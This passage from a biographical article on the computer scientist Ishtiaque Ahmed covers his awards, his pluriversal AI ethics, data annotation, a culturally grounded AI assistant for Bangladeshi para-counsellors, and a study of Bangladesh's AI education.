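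The scores combine the content of the answers with the model's confidence, which the team calculated as a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word). For example, two equally weighted tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.6. The models gave plausible explanations at first but often did not keep to these explanations when answering the later questions.

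The result depends on the team's rule for toxic texts, which is open to dispute. A slur may be toxic only when combined with hostile intent, since people also quote slurs to condemn them. A model that gave "slur" and "hostile intent" as two reasons, then said neither was sufficient alone, would lose marks for a sensible answer. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the findings do not show how today's leading models would perform.

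### Teaching, awards and present posts

Ahmed's main undergraduate course in his first years at Toronto was Computers and Society. He taught it four times between spring 2018 and autumn 2019, to classes of 160, and Mathew Zaleski taught it with him three of those times. His graduate courses in the same period were Inclusive Computing, Critical Thinking for HCI, and Computing and Global Development.

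He also co-directs PRISM, a departmental programme that prepares students from marginalized communities for further study in computer science, according to KMDI. He leads a weekly reading group on critical data science and co-organizes the monthly Critical Computing Seminar, whose speakers examine computing in relation to marginalization, bias and oppression. In *Critical Computing Seminar (March 21)*, Ahmed (2025) announced to colleagues a talk by Aakash Gautam of the University of Pittsburgh on design projects with trafficking survivors in Nepal and formerly incarcerated people in the United States. Gautam planned to ask whether such academic work leads to any public good.

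The table lists Ahmed's main dated awards since 2017, apart from the equipment grant. The sums come from his CV.

| Year | Award | Awarding body | Sum or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Discovery Grant | Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC) | C$125,000 |
| 2018 | Early Researcher Award | Connaught, University of Toronto | C$25,000 |
| 2019 | Fulbright Centennial Fellowship | Institute of International Education | US$25,000 |
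| 2023 | Award for Inclusion Research | Google | Data practices of rural communities |
| 2023–24 | Community Partnership Research Program | Connaught, University of Toronto | AI against online hate |
| 2024 | Future Leader | Computing Research Association | Recognition |

The University of Toronto's profile of Ahmed confirms the Fulbright, Google and Connaught honours and NSERC's support, but not the individual NSERC grant. It also lists a Facebook Faculty Research Award and a Microsoft AI & Society Fellowship, without giving their years. According to the university's *Ishtiaque Ahmed receives 2023 Google Award for Inclusion Research* (2023), the Google project aims to combine rural communities' traditional ways of keeping data with modern AI systems.

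Two of the grants support closely related work on content moderation. Ahmed planned to use the Connaught partnership award to build and evaluate a "community-powered" AI system against hate aimed at Chinese and Muslim communities in Canada. His partners are the Foundation for a Path Forward and the Chinese Canadian National Council for Social Justice, according to the University of Toronto's *Ishtiaque Ahmed receives Connaught Community Partnership Research Program award*. He, Guha and the linguist Shohini Bhattasali also won a Catalyst Grant of up to $100,000 from the university's Data Sciences Institute. Their project aims to reduce harmful content with "pluralistic justifications", according to the university's *Computer Science faculty members awarded Catalyst Grants from Data Sciences Institute*.

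In 2024 Ahmed gave the opening keynote at the Participatory Design Conference in Malaysia, as reported in the University of Toronto's *Prof. Ahmed delivers keynote at PDC 2024* (2024). In participatory design, the people who will use a technology help design it.

Toronto promoted him to associate professor between 24 November 2023, when the university still called him an assistant professor, and March 2025, when he signed the seminar notice with the new title. He keeps his cross-appointment in the Faculty of Information and still directs Third Space. He is also one of three associate directors of the Knowledge Media Design Institute (KMDI), alongside Myrtede Alfred and Anastasia Kuzminykh. KMDI's *About Us* page gives his title as "Professor", but the department's *Research Stream Faculty* directory lists him as an associate professor.

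## The Schwartz Reisman fellowship and work on AI ethics

From 2021 to 2023, Ahmed was a faculty fellow at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. Each two-year fellowship supports one research project, and fellows also take part in the institute's workshops, seminars and conferences.

Ahmed was already a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) when he applied his studies of Bangladesh to the ethics of AI. According to the institute's *Four new SRI faculty fellows*, he proposed to bring moral practices from the Global South, including those rooted in faith and tradition, into a largely Western debate. He was studying how rural and religious communities in Bangladesh handle data and "define intelligence through their local ethics".

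By the end of his term he had developed what he called a "pluriversal ethics" for AI. "Pluriversal" is a term from decolonial theory for a world with room for many worldviews. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI faculty fellows advance interdisciplinary research on the social impacts of AI* credits him with six papers, three invited talks and new collaborations with four universities. It also mentions insights from Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, beyond his fieldwork in Bangladesh, but does not set out the principles of his ethics. A seminar he gave during the fellowship is a better guide to his reasoning.

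Ahmed's fellowship at the Schwartz Reisman Institute ended in 2023, though many biographies still list him as a fellow. In October 2026, the institute's *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed leads project pioneering culturally grounded AI for mental health* described him as a faculty affiliate.

### Betting, witchcraft and craft

Ahmed built the seminar around two questions about ethical AI: "whose intelligence?" and "whose ethics?" He discussed three studies in rural Bangladesh with Sharifa Sultana, then a doctoral student at Cornell. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Hope, faith, and stories* describes all three.

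The first was about villagers who watch cricket together at a tea stall and bet on the matches. Faith, nationalism, luck and hope played a much bigger role in their choices than home advantage, past results and injuries, which a Western bettor might consider.

The second case was witchcraft. A villager with a broken hand may go to a doctor or nurse for a splint and painkillers, and then to a witch to find out why the injury happened. The witch asks about family relations, money and other pressures, and tries to treat the present trouble and prevent more. Sultana and Ahmed (2019) had already written about witchcraft in a CHI paper, *Witchcraft and HCI*, whose subtitle includes "Morality, Modernity, and Postcolonial Computing".

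The last case in the talk concerned craft, such as the Nakshi-Katha, an embroidered quilt in which a woman may record the important events of her year alongside myths and religious festivals. The meaning of a quilt depends on who made it, where and with what materials, whereas a bar chart can display almost any set of numbers. This part of the talk drew on *Seeing in Context*, a six-month ethnography of how quilt makers, makers of Hindu idols and witchcraft practitioners keep records and tell stories in their own visual forms.

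Ahmed argues for ethical pluralism, the view that more than one ethical tradition can validly guide technology. AI researchers treat standards such as probability, medical evidence and abstract data as universal, but the villagers use other standards, and their practices meet needs that a clinic or a chart may not. A system designed only around the researchers' standards will ignore those practices or treat them as errors, which weakens the villagers' voice. Ahmed therefore wants ethical frameworks that start from local hopes, faith and stories.

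Some of the cases support this better than others. The witch and the quilt maker each provide something that a splint or a bar chart does not. Betting is harder to defend as another form of intelligence, because hope does not change who wins, and a villager who ignores the injury list will probably lose money to one who reads it. But the villagers may not be betting mainly for money. If a bet on the national team is a show of loyalty, an app that "corrected" it would not serve the bettor's purpose.

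Respect for local norms may also protect harmful ones. In Ahmed's own material, for example, caste governs the making of Hindu idols, and only certain family members may train for the work. A design tool that faithfully followed this tradition would help keep everyone else out. Pluralism can accept several traditions without accepting every rule in them, but it needs some way to decide which rules to reject, and the three cases do not provide one.

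The institute's account of the seminar records no reply from Ahmed to this objection. He answered a related question from Kristen Bos, a historian at Toronto, who asked whether his findings might apply to Indigenous worldviews in North America. He thought that they had wide uses, but warned scholars not to assume that they transfer without "doing the work" of comparison. This is sensible advice for applying findings elsewhere, but it does not address a norm that causes harm in the place it comes from.

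His earlier research suggests a possible answer. With Protibadi, he and his colleagues began with the women who suffered harassment in Dhaka rather than deferring to what men there tolerated. The same approach to idol making would mean asking the people whom caste excludes as well as the established makers. This is an inference from his practice, and designers would still have to choose between the two groups when they disagreed.

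### Annotation and ground truth

Machine learning makes such choices unavoidable because someone has to turn disputed judgements into labels. Developers use these labels, known as ground truth, to train or test a model. In his later work, Ahmed argues that annotators' decisions and working conditions shape ground truth, so it is not a neutral record of the world. For example, an annotator who earns a few cents per comment has little reason to find out whether an unfamiliar word is a slur.

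At the end of his fellowship, Ahmed told SRI that moderation systems have too little data from vulnerable communities, and that these communities lack "enough representation among the human moderators". More data would therefore solve only part of the problem if the same people kept labelling it.

A lot can depend on how a data set is labelled, including one from Ahmed's own team. For *Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge*, Hasan, SP and colleagues (2026) started with 402 counselling records in Bangla and ended with 69 annotated cases. The records were written by para-counsellors, who support people in distress after a few weeks of training. Of the six annotators, a person with lived experience of mental illness and two public health researchers removed names and other identifying details. Two psychologists then judged whether each record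 supported a link between cause and effect and whether the recommended help was suitable. They decided uncertain cases jointly with a psychiatrist.

According to Wellcome's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors in Low-Resource Community Mental Health*, para-counsellors' limited training and tools lead to errors such as blaming all distress on financial hardship. In a hypothetical case, a day labourer is in debt and cannot sleep, and the para-counsellor records "financial hardship" as the cause. The psychologist may accept this, or may notice a family dispute further down the record and ask for a discussion. If the label stands, a model that learns from the case will connect sleeplessness with money.

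These annotators had better conditions than many because they could discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. But the psychologists split the cases evenly, so most labels probably rest on one psychologist's clinical judgement, unless that psychologist raised a concern. The annotator with lived experience worked on privacy and the quality of the narratives, while clinicians determined the causes. People with lived experience had more influence later, when they joined para-counsellors and clinicians in a workshop to choose the concepts and links that the team's AI system would use.

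### An AI assistant for para-counsellors

Hasan and colleagues' paper comes from the pilot for Ahmed's largest current project. Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds health research, has given his team $1.8 million over two years to build and test an AI assistant for para-counsellors in Bangladesh, which has about one therapist for every 85,000 people.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute illustrates the problem with the Bangla phrase *manoshik chap*, which it translates as "tension". A client may use the phrase for worries that are economic, social and spiritual at once, and a language model that translates it as "anxiety" or "depression" can misread the whole situation. Ahmed told the institute that cultural alignment "should not be a finishing touch".

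The institute does not name the grant's currency, and neither Wellcome's project page nor that of its Bangladeshi partner mPower gives an amount. The sum may be in Canadian dollars, because the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* marks another grant as "US$", but one article is weak evidence of the institute's usual practice. The money probably came from the scheme described in Wellcome's *Generative AI for anxiety, depression and psychosis*, which offered up to £3 million for up to two years. The sum would be within that limit in either US or Canadian dollars.

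Third Space leads the research. The SAJIDA Foundation, a non-profit whose community mental health programme supplied the pilot's records, will deploy the assistant. mPower, a social enterprise in Bangladesh, is responsible for the technology and the interface. The grantholders also include Farig Sadeque of BRAC University and Helal Ahmed of Faridpur Medical College.

A para-counsellor usually sees a client for four to six sessions and refers serious cases to a psychologist, a psychiatrist or a telephone service. Between sessions, the assistant can draft a response from the counsellor's summary of what the client said. It can also answer the counsellor's questions about therapeutic methods and local ways of talking about distress. The counsellor then uses, edits or discards its suggestions.

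The assistant never communicates with clients. Hasan and colleagues give three reasons: a chatbot has no clinical accountability, it may misinterpret someone in a harmful way, and it lacks the understanding that comes from a lasting relationship. Having a para-counsellor in between keeps a person responsible for what the client hears. But this protection depends on the para-counsellor noticing bad suggestions. The project exists because para-counsellors have little training or supervision, so they could miss a mistake that is fluently worded.

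In the pilot, the team compared two ways of giving a language model local knowledge. One was retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds up to three similar passages from past cases and adds them to the model's instructions. The other was a knowledge graph, a map of concepts joined by labelled links. It might link economic hardship to lost sleep, and lost sleep to a belief that spirits are the cause. The graph has 308 concepts and, according to the paper, 642 links, although its breakdown of links by type adds up to 822.

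The team screened 17 models. People with lived experience, public health researchers, psychologists and psychiatrists then rated answers from four of the models on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

| Model | Average rating with retrieved cases | Average rating with the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 | 2.4 |

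All four models did better with the graph. One automatic measure of similarity to reference answers also rose slightly for all four, but another fell for three, which supports the team's view that automatic scores are not enough to judge this kind of advice.

The ratings are encouraging but limited. The raters came from the same groups that had helped to label the data and design the graph, so they may have preferred answers that resembled their own advice. Every category score in the first comparison is a whole or half number, as an average of two ratings would be, so there were probably few raters. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The weakest model gained most from the graph and GPT-4.1 gained least, so it is unclear how much a current leading model would gain.

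The answers remained weakest on clients' family, personal and economic circumstances, which are central to the project's purpose. The graph may also have carried over the para-counsellors' habit of blaming clients' problems on money. For each question, the software could add up to ten chains of causes related to poverty. mPower's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors in Low-Resource Mental Health Settings* acknowledges that the pilot revealed a risk of bias in the raw records and says the partners changed the system's design as a result.

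The full test will involve 15 para-counsellors and about 450 clients at ten sites. The partners expect to collect between 1,800 and 2,700 accounts of sessions. About 100 people with lived experience and 20 clinicians and cultural experts will also take part. The partners will evaluate whether the assistant is usable, safe and culturally relevant, and whether it could improve the para-counsellors' skills. mPower's outline includes no comparison group working without the assistant and no measure of whether clients recover. Without these, the test could show that para-counsellors like the tool and use it safely, but not that their clients are better off.

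### AI readiness and policy in Bangladesh

Projects like this one need local engineers who can build AI systems and recognize their risks. *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad et al., 2026) examined whether the country's universities are producing such engineers. Ahmed was the last of the eight authors. The team reviewed 35 computing programmes and interviewed 59 people (25 students, 9 lecturers and 25 professionals from five technology companies). It also used a UNESCO framework to compare five leading programmes with strong foreign ones.

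None of the five programmes had a dedicated course on AI ethics. They taught AI mostly as theory, and one graduate had learned to derive the main training algorithm for neural networks by hand without training a model. BUET, where Ahmed had taught AI more than a decade earlier, had the same weakness. Lecturers blamed a shortage of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and an approval process that could take months or years to bring a new topic to students.

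A senior manager described a junior developer, fresh from university, who built a model to score essays for a government project. The developer used real students' data without their consent, and the model put rural students at a disadvantage and leaked personal information. The company lost a major contract. This is one manager's account, and a single ethics course might not have prevented the failure, but the account shows the gap in ethics teaching more concretely than a list of missing courses does.

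Few of the teachers or engineers were women. No women taught AI in the University of Dhaka's two programmes, and all nine lecturers the team interviewed were men. One student said that men shared news of internships in their WhatsApp groups.

The study's subtitle includes the perspective of government, but its list of interviewees includes nobody from government, so its account of policy relies on documents. The team also reports about six hours of recordings, although 59 interviews of at least 45 minutes would total more than 44 hours. The finding about ethics courses is the most reliable because anyone can check it against the published syllabuses.

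Sultana and colleagues suggest computing facilities shared by several universities and short ethics units that lecturers could add to existing courses without waiting for full approval. They also warn that Bangladeshi graduates may end up annotating data for foreign AI systems instead of designing systems for local needs. This warning connects the country's training problem to Ahmed's argument about ground truth, because annotators seldom choose the categories they apply.

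Ahmed and several of his co-authors took part in a public discussion at the University of Dhaka on 5 January 2026. DBTech's *Experts Emphasize Responsible AI and Local Infrastructure* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that he told the audience AI uses a great deal of electricity and water, which is a serious difficulty for a country with limited resources, and that Bangladesh should plan its AI infrastructure accordingly. The meeting generally called for domestic models and infrastructure, and the readiness study describes a shortage of processors, but meeting either need would increase electricity and water use. Universities could limit the increase by sharing machines, while training large models in Bangladesh would add to it.

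A biography of Ahmed also describes him as national AI consultant for Bangladesh to the United Nations Development Programme. The title alone does not show what advice he has given or whether the government has acted on it.

In this work, Ahmed's concerns about harm from AI are mostly about systems already in use or close to it: models that misread distress, moderation that fails minorities, and infrastructure that a poor country cannot easily supply. The readiness study does mention AI safety by name, noting that none of Bangladesh's relevant laws explicitly covers it. Ahmed also co-authored a 2024 paper on governing highly advanced language models, though this does not commit him to a particular view of how dangerous they are or whether people could lose control of them.
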